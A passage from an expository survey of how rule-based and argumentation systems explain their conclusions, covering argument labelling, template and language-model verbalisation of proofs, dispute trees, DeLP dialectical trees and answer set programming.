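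The group also let the claim of one argument serve as data or context for another, so arguments can form chains as rules do.

### From trace to text

The method has four steps.

1. The programmer labels every condition in a rule as *class*, *data*, *cond* or *qual*. In the rule for "old", being a man is class, the age is data, the test against 70 is cond (a condition on the data), and not being Tibetan is qual (a qualification). The rule's conclusion is always the claim, so it needs no label.
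2. An interpreter searches for a proof by backward chaining. The labels play no part in the proof, so they cannot change what the program concludes.
3. The interpreter stores the trace as parts of an argument. Conditions labelled class become the context, data stays data, cond goes into the warrant, and qual becomes the rebuttal. If the interpreter already has an argument for some claim, it refers to that argument and doesn't prove the claim again.
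4. A separate module turns the stored parts into text.

Suppose the program also has a rule that a human is a man if he is male. When a user asks the interpreter to show that John is old, it reports a proof with two arguments, a1 and a2. It stores these parts, translated here into English.

| Part | Argument a1 | Argument a2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | John is old | John is a man |
| Data | John's age is 80 | John is male |
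| Warrant | John is old if his age is over 70 | John is a man if he is male |
| Context | John is a man (see a2) | John is human |
| Basis | Anything is old if it is a man and its age is over 70 | Anything is a man if it is human and male |
| Rebuttal | John is not Tibetan | None |

The interpreter compared 80 with 70 during the proof, but the argument doesn't show that comparison. The condition appears only as the words "over 70" in the warrant.

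Templates then turn each part into a simple sentence. As in MYCIN, one template serves many rules, because the programmer only has to say what type of word a predicate is. (A predicate is a property or relation, such as "old".) One type uses the pattern "X is Y". The structure of the argument determines the order, and a final stage puts in pronouns. The text for John has three sentences:

- from the data, "John is old because his age is 80";
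- from the warrant, "John is old if his age is greater than 70";
- from the rebuttal, "John is not Tibetan".

The system shows the context and the basis only if the reader asks for them. A reader who asks learns that John is a man and that the limit of 70 is for men, and can go on to a2 to see why John counts as a man.

A longer example uses a fictional nationality law. Under one rule, a person is a citizen of Eden if he is male, his father is a citizen, he is over 16, and he is neither a murderer nor an exile. The explanation of why Abel is a citizen begins with the facts that his father is a citizen and that Abel is 23. It then gives the rule about fathers and age, and adds that Abel is not a murderer or an exile.

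Bench-Capon and colleagues call this an "excellent explanation", and for Abel it probably is. But it leaves out the condition that he is male, because the programmer labelled that condition as "class". If Abel had a 20-year-old sister who read the same text, she would conclude that she is a citizen too, but under this rule she isn't.

### The British Nationality Act

In the 1980s, a team at Imperial College London turned much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program, which became the best-known legal program of its kind. *Argument-Based Explanation of the British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Bench-Capon, Coenen and Orton, 1993) presents a new version of the first six sections with labels on the conditions. This version was meant to test whether the labels would work on real legislation, not for practical use.

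They made three changes to the method. They restored backing, as a pointer to the source of each rule. They added a label, *system*, for steps that the program needs but readers don't. And they replaced the paragraph of text with a dialogue that let readers move around the argument by choosing from a menu. "Why" leads from a claim to its data, "so" to the warrant, "presupposing" to the class conditions, "unless" to the exceptions, and "on account of" to the backing.

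In one example, Danny was born in the UK on 8 April 1973 and applied for registration as a citizen on 23 August 1985. The program ran on 8 September 1991 and concluded that he was a citizen, with the date of his application as the relevant date. If a user asks for a MYCIN-style explanation, the program gives two reasons, that Danny was entitled to registration and that he applied. If the user asks how he was entitled, it gives three more: he was born in the UK, he is at least ten, and he satisfies a rule about absences of more than 90 days. If the user then asks how the program concluded that he is at least ten, the reply includes the line 1983 = 1973 + 10.

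When the reader asks "why", the dialogue gives the application first. It gives the entitlement only if the reader chooses "presupposing", and it never shows the addition. Bench-Capon and colleagues argue that this makes it clearer that the application fixes the date and the entitlement is a precondition for it. The older explanation lists the two facts side by side.

The separation can mislead readers. When the reader chooses "so", the program displays the statement that a person is a citizen from a certain date if he applied for registration on that date. That statement is false on its own, because not everyone who applies is entitled. The missing condition appears under "presupposing", but readers have little reason to look there unless they suspect something is missing.

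Today's date causes a subtler problem. The paper treats it as something users already know, and in the sample dialogue the reader moves on before seeing it. The printed rules test whether Danny is ten on the day the program runs, not on the day he applied. This makes no difference for Danny, who was twelve when he applied. But if a child applied at nine and the program ran a year later, it would conclude that the child had been a citizen since the date of that application. This looks like a mistake in the rules, and the date that the reader skips is the best clue to it.

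Labelling was also harder than it had been for John. Every rule in the Act is about persons, so there were few kinds of thing to distinguish with the label "class". The group widened the label to cover preconditions such as Danny's entitlement. They often had to correct labels, because the role of a condition became clear only after they had written later rules. They admit that labelling needs a more principled approach.

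The program leaves some decisions to the user. It asks whether a parent is "settled" in the UK, because that depends on the Immigration Act 1971, which the group had not represented. It does the same for the 90-day rule and the Home Secretary's discretion. The group says that information the user supplied should need no explanation. That is reasonable for an official who knows the law, but less so for a member of the public who guessed. The group also made the comparison between the two kinds of explanation itself, and it reports no trial with users.

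### Who decides what to leave out?

If a programmer mistakenly swaps two labels in the rule for "old", so that being a man is labelled "data" and the age is labelled "class", the program will reach the same conclusion by the same steps. But it will explain that John is old because he is a man. No logical check can catch this mistake, because the proof is sound either way.

When such an explanation leaves something out, the omission comes from a programmer's guess about future readers, and the trace contains no evidence for that guess. If the programmer leaves a whole rule unlabelled, the dialogue presents the rule's conclusion as a plain fact, even though the program derived it. Whether such omissions make an explanation unfaithful is a separate question, but readers should at least know that somebody chose what to include.

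The programmer makes the guess once for each rule, but readers need different things. If John comes from Lhasa, anyone will ask about the exception first. The dialogue helps by letting readers ask for what they need, but Danny's case shows that this depends heavily on their knowing what to ask.

In JEMAH, a machine-translation system, the programmer records how important each grammar rule is and which group of users it matters to. Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* lists three groups: translators, linguists and grammar writers. Unlike the Liverpool labels, this scheme accounts for differences between audiences, but it grades whole rules, so it cannot separate the important conditions in a rule from the trivial ones.

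Bench-Capon learned about audiences as a civil servant, when he prepared arguments for and against policies. He recalls that the argument that convinced the minister was not always the one the minister used to sell the policy to the public. A program that uses the labels cannot substitute a different argument in this way, because everything it offers comes from its own proof. A language model composes its text freely, so it has no such restriction.

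### What templates guarantee

Many recent systems still use templates. *XAI-LAW* (2026) models legal decisions in a logic program and uses descriptions attached to the rules and facts to produce an indented tree of sentences. One tree shows why Carlo is guilty of injuring Beatrice, and each indented line gives the reason for the line above it.

*Moxia* (2026) describes a system for mathematical problems in which the component that writes the explanation receives only the trace, not the problem, so it cannot introduce a step of its own. The system uses a language model only to read the question. For one query, the model contributed two numbers, n = 7 and k = 3. Of 4,780 correct answers in the test set, 4,770 came with a derivation. Three of the others came from a fallback component that has no derivation to show, and for the remaining seven the system reported that no explanation was available.

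Colombo, Ceri and colleagues (2025), in *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, work out in advance the patterns in which a set of business rules can combine and prepare templates from them. They say this guarantees correct and complete explanations, while those from language models may leave out something critical.

These guarantees cover which facts and steps appear in the text, but not the wording of the templates, because a person writes the sentence for each rule and may get it wrong. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes templates as faithful by construction but inflexible, because someone has to write new ones for each domain. A language model needs no templates and usually writes more fluently, but it may add, drop or alter statements.

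### What language models alter and drop

Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Hitori Puzzles*, tested a language model on proofs about Hitori, a puzzle in which the player shades squares in a grid of numbers. No number may appear twice unshaded in the same row or column, shaded squares may not share an edge, and the unshaded squares must stay connected.

A solver's proof that one five-by-five puzzle has a single solution is 82,438 characters long. Researchers replaced it with a short proof for each square, starting with the easy squares so that later proofs could build on earlier results. Together, the short proofs were less than one twenty-fifth the length of the original. For steps that depended on keeping the squares connected and had no short proof, they used a picture.

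They then gave the short proofs to the model DeepSeek R1, along with the state of the board, definitions and three worked examples. They sampled 275 steps from 55 puzzles, and two expert annotators rated each explanation from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings across two versions of the prompt.

| Rating | Trivial steps | Complex steps |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is correct | 2.96–3.34 | 4.40–4.48 |
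| It covers everything needed from the proof | 3.94–4.24 | 4.44–4.52 |
| It contains false statements (lower is better) | 2.40–2.52 | 1.42–1.64 |

The model did worse on the easy steps. Ratings for completeness stayed fairly high, so the main problem was false or imprecise statements rather than missing ones. The paper suggests that the model "overthinks" when a proof is very short, and that the worked examples looked more like the complex steps. The annotators also agreed less about these easy steps, partly because one was more lenient about imprecise wording.

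Two of the explanations printed in the paper show how small the alterations can be. In one, the model has to explain why a certain square must stay unshaded. In the proof, shading that square forces two touching squares in the last column to be shaded, which is against the rules. In the model's version, the lower of those two squares "must remain unshaded", but in the next line both are shaded. The explanation reaches the right conclusion and mentions only squares from the proof, but it contradicts itself.

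In the other explanation, the model wrote that shading a square between two 3s would "allow" both 3s to stay unshaded. Shading it would actually force them to stay unshaded, and the proof needs the word "force" because there is no contradiction without it.

A model can also report the wrong steps. Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2026), in *ProofTeller*, gave nine language models verified proofs about cell biology, recipes and drone flights, and asked them to pick out the key steps. The researchers measured the depth of each chosen step, from 0 at the conclusion to 1 at the deepest level of the proof. Two graduate students given the same task chose steps from all over the proofs, with an average depth of about 0.4. Most of the models strongly favoured steps close to the conclusion.

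Five annotators also rated summaries of the proofs. For faithfulness, the students' summaries averaged 4.80, while those of the four models in this part of the study averaged between 3.76 and 4.00. For coverage, the students' summaries again averaged 4.80, two models scored 4.60 and 4.63, and the other two scored below 3.9. These were small or older models, so the gap may differ in size for the strongest models of 2026.

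In a follow-up, the group tested whether a model needs the proof. They gave two models either the full proof or only the starting statements from which the conclusion follows, and asked for a message of about 20 words. Seven experts compared the messages in 120 cases. The message from the full proof won in 40.0% of cases, the message from the starting statements won in 23.3%, and the rest had no clear winner.

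The averages hide a large difference between subjects. For drones, experts preferred the message written from the full proof 82.5% of the time. The proof helped the model warn that a drone might crash into a rock, whereas with only the starting statements it reported a position and a high speed. For biology, experts preferred the message written from the starting statements alone, by 45.0% to 17.5%. In one example, the model given those statements named glioblastoma, a type of cancer, while the model given the full proof wrote only of "cancer models". The paper suggests that the specific name had already dropped out by the later steps of the proof, which models favour.

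### Combining the two, and checking the result

One compromise is to use templates to turn the facts into sentences and a language model to join the sentences. *A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization* (Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo, 2026) compared this with giving a model the raw facts and a description of each predicate's meaning. The facts came from a logic program's explanations of Sudoku moves, and the same model, Mistral 3 24B, wrote the final text in both versions. Seven researchers in the field judged 15 sets of explanations without knowing which version was which.

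| Measure | Templates, then model | Model with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the solver's facts | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Logically correct | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Logically incorrect | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Clarity, out of 5 | 3.78 | 3.41 |
| Preferred | 46% | 28% |

(The remaining judgements of logical correctness were "unclear".) Templates scored better on every measure, though there were only 15 sets and the gap in faithfulness is small. A score of 0.79 also shows that a text generated from accurate sentences can still be inaccurate. The experts' comparison didn't include a version made from templates alone, so it doesn't show how much the final rewriting worsened the text.

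In a separate test on requests to a fashion shop, Alviano and colleagues found that models without templates or descriptions often left out important names and values. Descriptions alone scored almost as high as templates on similarity to reference texts, so templates may matter more for derivations than for plain lists of facts.

Rodriguez and colleagues avoid human judges by testing whether a reader could recover the original record from the explanation. Their records are certificates, which show that a system has or lacks some property, for example by listing the states it passes through. One neural network turns the certificate into English, and a second tries to rebuild the certificate from the English alone. An ordinary program then compares the facts in the original, F(C), with the facts in the rebuilt version, F(C′):

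soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Soundness falls if the explanation mentions a state that was not in the certificate, and completeness falls if it leaves out a state that was. If a certificate contains five facts and the rebuilt version contains four of them plus one invented fact, both scores are 4/5. The paper treats soundness as essential and completeness as an editorial choice, since a reader may not want all ten states on a path.

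They tested 16 pairings of general language models and their own small trained model on 420 certificates from financial compliance. The best pairing produced sound explanations for 76.1% of the certificates, and the trained model did so for 90.0%. However, the comparison favors the trained model, because the checking program that scores its explanations also helps choose among several possible wordings of each one. With one fixed setting, the trained model reached 61.7%.

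When a check fails, the network that rebuilds the certificate may also be at fault, since it wrongly rejects some good explanations. An explanation that passes may still mislead people, because the two networks train together and the second may learn to recover facts from misleading wording. The checking program compares states and paths, so it would probably miss an error like "allow" for "force", which keeps all the facts but changes the reasoning between them.

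## How is a conclusion explained when it had to survive objections?

If a conclusion had to survive objections, its derivation is only part of the explanation. In Toni's example, you should take the lasagna only because you may have a fork, but a derivation of "take it" from "it looks delicious" leaves out the fork. A fuller explanation also includes the objections and their answers, and there is often more than one way to answer an objection.

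### Arguments and attacks

Researchers usually model an exchange of arguments and objections as an argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. It leaves out the arguments' contents, so it works equally well for medicine and law.

*On Computing Explanations in Argumentation* (Fan and Toni, 2015) uses the example of choosing a cheap, quiet place to stay in London. Student rooms at Imperial College are both cheap and quiet, the John Howard Hotel is neither, and the Ritz is quiet but expensive.

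| Argument | Content | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Choose Imperial | Nothing |
| B | Why not the John Howard? | A |
| C | Why not the Ritz? | A |
| D | The John Howard is not quiet | B |
| E | The Ritz is not cheap, and neither is the John Howard | B and C |
| F | The Ritz is fully booked | C |
| G | London has good public transport | Nothing |

B and C are questions, but they count as arguments here because each gives a reason to doubt A.

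A set of arguments is admissible if it meets two conditions:

- No argument in the set attacks an argument in the set.
- Whenever an argument attacks a member of the set, some member attacks that argument in return.

The set {A} is not admissible because it does not counter B or C. Adding D counters B but not C. The set {A, E} is admissible because E attacks both B and C.

We could therefore explain the choice of Imperial by pointing out that A belongs to an admissible set, but Fan and Toni object that this gives no relevant reason for A. The set {A, E, G} is also admissible, and it includes the argument that London has good public transport, which doesn't help in choosing between three places in London.

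They borrow a principle from the philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith: to explain why I believe something, I give my justification for it. Anything that adds nothing to the justification should stay out of the explanation. To make this exact, they define when an argument X defends an argument Y. It does so if one of these is true:

- X and Y are the same argument.
- X attacks an argument that attacks Y.
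- X defends some argument that in turn defends Y.

A set of arguments is related admissible if it is admissible and contains at least one argument that every member of the set defends. Such an argument is called a topic of the set. An explanation of an argument A is any related admissible set that has A as a topic.

This definition excludes G from every explanation of A because G attacks nothing and so defends only itself. The five explanations of A are {A, E}, {A, D, E}, {A, D, F}, {A, E, F} and {A, D, E, F}.

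### Dispute trees

A program can find such explanations by building dispute trees. A dispute tree sets out a debate between a proponent, who defends a claim, and an opponent. Both are fictional, and a single program plays both sides. The tree follows four rules:

1. The root is a proponent node, and it holds the argument in question.
2. Below each proponent node is one opponent node for *every* argument that attacks it.
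3. Below each opponent node is at most *one* proponent node, which holds an argument that attacks it.
4. The tree has no other nodes.

A dispute tree is admissible if every opponent node has an answer below it and no argument appears on both sides. (In the version that Čyras and colleagues use, rule 3 requires exactly one answer, so a debate with an unanswered objection isn't a dispute tree at all.)

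The rules require the opponent to raise every available objection, while the proponent needs only one good answer to each. The accommodation example has two possible answers to B and two to C, which gives four trees. The defence set of a tree is the set of arguments on its proponent nodes.

| Tree | Answer to B | Answer to C | Defence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | D | E | {A, D, E} |
| T2 | D | F | {A, D, F} |
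| T3 | E | E | {A, E} |
| T4 | E | F | {A, E, F} |

All four trees are admissible, and their defence sets are all explanations of A. The fifth explanation, {A, D, E, F}, is not the defence set of any tree, because each tree has one answer to each of the two objections and so can include at most two of the three defenders. To get the fifth explanation, a program has to build several trees and combine their defence sets. It can do this only if no argument is on the proponent's side in one tree and on the opponent's side in another.

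Fan and Toni prove a theorem that links trees to explanations:

- If a dispute tree for an argument is admissible, its defence set is an explanation of that argument.
- If S is an explanation of an argument, then that argument has an admissible dispute tree whose defence set lies within S.

The proof builds on an earlier result about admissible trees. In an admissible tree, rule 2 places every argument that attacks a proponent's argument below it, and each attacker has an answer on the proponent's side, so the defence set answers every attack. No member of the defence set attacks another, because rule 2 would then put the attacker on the opponent's side as well, which an admissible tree doesn't allow. The defence set is therefore admissible. Each proponent node below the root attacks an opponent node, which attacks the proponent node above it. The lower proponent node therefore defends the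 one two levels up, which defends the next, and so on to the root, so every member of the defence set defends the topic.

For the other half, we start with an explanation S and build a tree in which the proponent takes every answer from S. An answer is always available because S is admissible. The opponent's arguments all attack members of S, and S contains no internal attacks, so none of them belongs to S and no argument is on both sides. The tree may not need everything in S, which is why the theorem guarantees only a defence set within S.

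### Which explanation should people get?

Fan and Toni sort explanations by size. A minimal explanation has the fewest arguments, and a compact one contains no smaller explanation. A maximal explanation has the most arguments, and a verbose one is not part of any larger explanation.

The minimal explanation of A is {A, E}, which reads "choose Imperial because neither hotel is cheap." The set {A, D, F} is larger but still compact, because neither D nor F can be removed. It reads "choose Imperial because the John Howard is noisy and the Ritz is full." {A, D, E, F} is both maximal and verbose. {A, D, E} is also an explanation, but it isn't compact, because E already counters every objection that D counters.

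E alone answers both objections, and so do D and F together, so no single defender is necessary. This matters when people use an explanation to predict what would happen if the facts changed. Someone who hears "because neither hotel is cheap" might expect the recommendation to change if both hotels cut their prices. It wouldn't, because the John Howard would still be noisy and the Ritz would still be full.

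Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, treat these three properties as separate ways to select an explanation. Minimality favours small sets of arguments because people usually prefer simpler explanations. An argument is sufficient for accepting another argument, A, if A needs no other argument to be accepted, and necessary if A cannot be accepted without it. They also apply necessity and sufficiency to rejected arguments. If two accepted arguments attack A, each is sufficient for rejecting A and neither is necessary.

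They also point out that a premise can be necessary even when no single argument is. Suppose that D and E both relied on the same guidebook. Only D and E answer the objection about the John Howard, so A would fail without the guidebook, although it could survive the loss of either argument. In an example based on a system that the Netherlands Police use, Borg and Bex show that necessity and sufficiency help reduce an explanation to its core reasons.

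The shortest explanation also depends on how the designer divided the material into arguments. Argument E contains two facts, that the Ritz is not cheap and that the John Howard is not cheap. If the designer had put these same facts in separate arguments, no single argument would have answered both objections. Four explanations with three arguments each would then have tied for shortest, and "neither is cheap" would have had no advantage over "one is noisy and the other is full".

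### Looking inside the arguments

In assumption-based argumentation, a system builds the framework's arguments from rules and assumptions. An opponent attacks an assumption by arguing for its contrary. In Ana's case, that argument was based on a recorded suspension.

An argument here is a finite tree with its claim at the root. When a rule supports a statement, the rule's conditions appear below that statement. Each branch ends in an assumption or a fact. A system can therefore build an argument by backward chaining from the claim, as it would build an ordinary proof, except that it may also stop at an assumption. An opponent builds an attacking argument the same way, starting from the contrary of one of the first argument's assumptions.

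Fan and Toni revise their accommodation example to show this. They drop the Ritz and add a new criterion, being near. Imperial is cheap, quiet and near, while the John Howard is only near. In English, there are two rules:

- **Rule 1:** Do not choose a place if another place meets some criterion that it does not, and it has no advantage over the other place.
- **Rule 2:** A place has an advantage over another if it meets some criterion that the other does not.

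The system assumes by default that each place is a good choice, that a place does not meet a given criterion, and that neither place has an advantage over the other. "Choose Imperial" is therefore an assumption that needs no supporting rule, so the explanation only has to show why the case against it fails.

That case consists of one argument. By Rule 1, don't choose Imperial, because the John Howard is near, Imperial is not, and Imperial has no advantage. The claim about the John Howard is a fact, but the other two are assumptions. The proponent can attack them in three ways, each of which gives a dispute tree:

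- Imperial *is* near.
- Imperial has an advantage, because it is cheap and the John Howard is not.
- Imperial has an advantage, because it is quiet and the John Howard is not.

Each explanation consists of "choose Imperial" and one answer, so all three are minimal. Nearness is not a reason to choose Imperial over the John Howard, because both places are near, although Fan and Toni write that each tree gives a different reason for that choice. Nearness only defeats the objection that the John Howard is better in that respect. The definition ensures that an explanation answers the objections, but not that it contains what a person would call the reason for the choice.

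Counting arguments can also be misleading, because an explanation with fewer arguments can rest on more assumptions that someone could question. In Fan and Toni's assumption-based version of the original attacks, {A, E} rests on two assumptions, while {A, D, F} rests on only one.

### The search behind the tree

A dispute tree is a finished product, and the search that produces one is called a dispute derivation. (Despite its name, a dispute derivation includes the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.)

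Čyras and colleagues describe a search over potential arguments, which are arguments under construction that still contain statements to deal with. The proponent starts with the claim and expands it backwards through the rules. A setting called the selection function determines whether the opponent attacks an assumption as soon as it appears or waits until the proponent's argument is complete. To answer an opponent's argument, the proponent picks one of its assumptions, called the culprit, and starts building an argument for its contrary.

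Here is one way the search could go for "choose Imperial".

| Step | Side | What the search does | In the finished tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proponent | Starts with "choose Imperial", which is an assumption | Yes |
| 2 | Opponent | Tries Rule 1 with "cheap", but nothing shows that the John Howard is cheap | No |
| 3 | Opponent | Tries Rule 1 with "quiet", and fails in the same way | No |
| 4 | Opponent | Tries Rule 1 with "near", and completes an argument against Imperial | Yes |
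| 5 | Proponent | Picks "Imperial has no advantage" as the culprit and tries Rule 2 with "near", assuming that the John Howard is not near | No |
| 6 | Opponent | Replies that the John Howard is near, which is a fact, so step 5 is a dead end | No |
| 7 | Proponent | Tries Rule 2 with "cheap", assuming that the John Howard is not cheap | Yes |
| 8 | Opponent | Looks for a way to show that the John Howard is cheap and finds none, so the search succeeds | No |

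The finished tree has three nodes, from steps 1, 4 and 7. It omits the opponent's failed attempts to find an objection and the proponent's failed attempt to find an answer. Leaving out steps 5 and 6 may matter to a reader, because they show that location doesn't favour Imperial. If the proponent had picked "Imperial is not near" as the culprit in step 5, the search would have succeeded immediately and produced the misleading explanation about nearness. As with Ana and the laboratory door, the order of the search determines which of several valid explanations the system gives.

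A dispute derivation also avoids repeating work. In T3, the argument E appears twice, once below each objection. If E faced an objection, the tree would have to show it and its answer in both places. The derivation instead keeps lists of the assumptions the proponent relies on and the culprits it has already attacked. It uses these lists to skip repeated attacks and to check that the proponent's assumptions don't conflict.

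The difference is greatest when a debate goes in circles. Suppose two witnesses each have one argument, that the other is lying. A dispute tree for the first witness's argument never ends, because the second witness attacks it, the first witness answers with the same argument, and so on. A search for an admissible tree can stop as soon as the second witness's argument comes up again, because it has already been countered.

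The endless tree is admissible because neither witness's argument appears on both sides. Its defence set contains only the first witness's argument, which defends itself. The second witness has a matching tree, so the method can explain why we should believe either one. Čyras and colleagues describe a stricter test that accepts only finite trees, and neither witness passes it. Borg and Bex distinguish between a credulous reasoner, who accepts an argument if it belongs to at least one acceptable set, and a sceptical one, who requires it to belong to all of them. An explanation should make clear which standard it uses, since "you can consistently believe this witness" is a much weaker claim than "you should believe this witness".

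### Is a dispute tree a report of the reasoning?

If a system reaches its conclusion through a dispute derivation and then displays the resulting tree, the tree faithfully shows the objections and answers on which the conclusion rests, though not the whole search. A system that found {A, E} and stopped would have to search further to produce the verbose explanation {A, D, E, F}. This longer explanation is correct about the framework, but it includes D and F, which played no part in reaching the conclusion.

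The tree may also come from a different process. *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) applies dispute trees to decisions such as choosing an investment. A "lean" explanation lists only the goals that an option meets, such as stability and low risk for bonds. An "argumentative" explanation presents a dispute in which the opponent questions whether bonds meet those goals and the proponent shows that they do. The paper proves that the arguments support exactly the decisions that its criteria define as good.

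That proof guarantees that the two methods give the same answer, but a program could pick bonds from a table of goals without building any arguments. Fan and Toni classify their explanations as "post-hoc complete", a category from a survey of the field. "Complete" refers to the match between decisions and explanations. If the program had used only the table, the dispute would still be a post hoc explanation.

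### Defeasible logic programming

In assumption-based argumentation, the opponent has to attack an assumption. *Defeasible logic programming* (García and Simari, 2014) describes DeLP, a system that lets arguments for opposite conclusions attack each other directly and compares their strength.

DeLP has two kinds of rules. A strict rule always holds, such as "if you are on vacation, you are not working." A defeasible rule gives a reason that other reasons may outweigh, such as "big waves usually make it a nice day for surfing." An argument is a minimal set of defeasible rules that, together with the facts and strict rules, yields the conclusion without contradiction.

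An argument can attack either the conclusion of another argument or a step on the way to it. DeLP then compares the attacker with the part it attacks. Designers can choose how to make the comparison, for example by ranking the rules. If the attacker is stronger, it is a proper defeater. If the two are equally strong or can't be compared, it is a blocking defeater. If it is weaker, it doesn't count. (A rule may also depend on a statement being unproven, and an argument that proves the statement defeats any argument that uses the rule.)

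The tutorial illustrates this with Bob, an opera fan. There is a show tonight, it is his birthday, and a friend is coming with her baby. DeLP can build four arguments:

- **O1:** Go, because there is a show tonight.
- **O2:** Don't go, because friends usually visit on Bob's birthday, and when they do he usually stays at home.
- **O3:** Go, because friends are coming and there is a show they could see together.
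- **O4:** Don't go, because one of the friends is bringing her baby.

O1 and O2 block each other. O3 is a proper defeater of O2, and O4 is a proper defeater of both O1 and O3.

To evaluate an argument, DeLP builds a dialectical tree with that argument at the root. Each argument in the tree, on either side of the debate, has all its defeaters below it. To keep the debate sensible, a line of argument must be finite and can't repeat an argument, the arguments on each side must be consistent with one another, and only a proper defeater can answer a blocking defeater.

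DeLP then marks the tree from the bottom up. It marks every argument with nothing below it as undefeated. It marks any other argument as defeated if at least one argument directly below it is undefeated, and as undefeated if all of them are defeated. Applying these rules to O1 gives this tree:

- O1, go: defeated
  - O2, don't go: undefeated
    - O3, go: defeated
      - O4, don't go: undefeated
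  - O4, don't go: undefeated

The tree for O2 comes out the other way:

- O2, don't go: undefeated
  - O1, go: defeated
    - O4, don't go: undefeated
  - O3, go: defeated
    - O4, don't go: undefeated

O4 has no defeaters, so its tree is a single undefeated node. The tree for O3 has only O4 below it, so O3 is defeated.

DeLP gives one of four answers to a question:

| Answer | When DeLP gives it |
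|---|---|
| Yes | At least one argument for the claim is undefeated |
| No | At least one argument for the opposite claim is undefeated |
| Undecided | Neither side has an undefeated argument |
| Unknown | The claim uses a term that does not occur in the program |

The answer to whether Bob should go to the opera is no. In a surfing example, DeLP is undecided about whether there are many surfers, because two arguments block each other. The two witnesses' arguments would also block each other if neither witness were more credible. Neither argument could be defended by repeating an argument, so both would be defeated.

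### Showing the whole debate

*Formalizing dialectical explanation support for argument-based reasoning in knowledge-based systems* (García, Chesñevar and colleagues, 2013) develops explanations based on these trees. According to the tutorial, each explanation contains every marked tree for the claim and for its opposite, in three groups: trees that establish the claim, trees that establish the opposite, and trees whose root is defeated. When Bob asks whether to go, the first group is empty, the second holds the trees for O2 and O4, and the third holds the trees for O1 and O3.

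Together, the four trees have 13 nodes, although there are only four arguments, and O4 accounts for six of the nodes. If we treat each defeat as an attack, Fan and Toni's 2015 method explains O4 with the set {O4} and O2 with the set {O2, O4}. These explanations are much shorter than the trees, but the method has none for O1 or O3, because no admissible set contains them. If Bob asks why he shouldn't go when there is a show tonight, the method can't explain what happened to the argument he has in mind. Fan and Toni acknowledge that they explain only why arguments hold. With the dialectical trees, Bob can see that DeLP took the show into account and what defeated the argument based on it.

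The accommodation example shows what each format includes when a claim does succeed. The last row treats each attack as a proper defeat.

| Explanation of A | Size | Objections shown | Answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set {A, E} | 2 arguments | None | E |
| The dispute tree T3 | 5 nodes | B and C | E, below each objection |
| The full dialectical tree | 7 nodes | B and C | D and E below B; E and F below C |

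The set is the shortest explanation because it leaves out the objections, so a reader may not see why the price of the Ritz matters. The dispute tree includes the objections but gives only one answer to each. The dialectical tree gives every answer, including ones the conclusion does not need. García and colleagues would also add a tree for every other argument for or against the claim.

Fan and Toni accept that trees are arguably more comprehensive, but they think sets answer the question "why is this argument accepted?" more directly. The tutorial addresses a different question, how an argument got its status, which also covers defeated arguments. It claims that people can understand the trees because they show all the arguments and their relations. That doesn't follow, since a 13-node tree about an evening at the opera may be harder to understand than a one-sentence explanation about a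 baby. The tutorial's suggestion that programmers use the trees to find errors is more convincing, because a programmer may well need to see every interaction.

Even the full set of trees leaves things out. DeLP's arguments list only defeasible rules, so the argument for going surfing omits the strict rule that someone on vacation is not working, although the conclusion depends on it. The trees also omit attackers that are too weak to be defeaters. O3 and O4 reach opposite conclusions, but O3 is weaker, so the tree for O4 shows no objection. The tree for O3 shows that O4 defeats it, but not which ranking of the rules decided this. Even if DeLP printed the ranking, Bob would not learn why a friend's baby should count for more than a night at the opera, because the program contains no such rule justification.

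## How does a system explain that something could not be shown?

A single rule may be enough to derive a claim, but a claim fails only when every rule that could have concluded it fails. Suppose Ben, who hasn't passed the course and has no escort, asks why he may not enter the laboratory. The system tried Rule 1 and found nothing to show that he is trained, then tried Rule 2, found no escort, and stopped. It therefore has no derivation to show him.

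The trace contains the failed attempts, but in a program with hundreds of rules, listing them all would make a very long answer. Not all of them are necessary, because a rule fails as soon as one of its conditions does. A system can therefore explain a failure by giving one failed condition for each rule that could have established the claim, whereas to explain a success it has to give one rule and all of that rule's conditions. If three rules each have two failed conditions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to explain the same failure, and the system or its designer has to choose one.

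### Answer set programming

Negation as failure, which the laboratory system uses for "not suspended", gets harder when proving each of two statements depends on failing to prove the other. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, gives the example of a 25-year-old donkey. Any donkey over 10 counts as old. An old donkey is sold if nothing shows that it is a musician, and any donkey is a musician if nothing shows that it is sold. To prove that the donkey is sold, a backward search has to check that it can't prove the donkey is a musician. That depends on whether it can prove the donkey is sold, so a naive search never stops.

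Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming that treats such a loop as a choice. Its solutions are answer sets, which are sets of statements that pass this test:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not x" where x is in the set.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Derive everything that follows from what is left. The set is an answer set if the result matches it exactly.

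For the set in which the donkey is old and sold, step 1 deletes the musician rule because it requires "not sold". Step 2 removes "not musician" from the selling rule, and step 3 then derives that the donkey is old and sold, so the set passes. The set in which the donkey is old and a musician also passes, so the program has two answer sets.

Most ASP solvers replace the variables in the rules with every possible value and then search for whole answer sets, which doesn't resemble how people reason. Schulz and Toni (2014), in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation*, point out that an answer set is a plain set of statements, with no structure to show why a statement is or isn't in it.

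### How s(CASP) proves a failure

s(CASP) is an ASP system that works backwards from a query. Before the search starts, it adds a second set of rules to the program, called dual rules. A dual rule succeeds whenever an attempt to prove the original statement would fail, according to *Computing Stable Models of Normal Logic Programs Without Grounding* (2017), which describes the system's predecessor. A negative conclusion can therefore have a derivation of its own.

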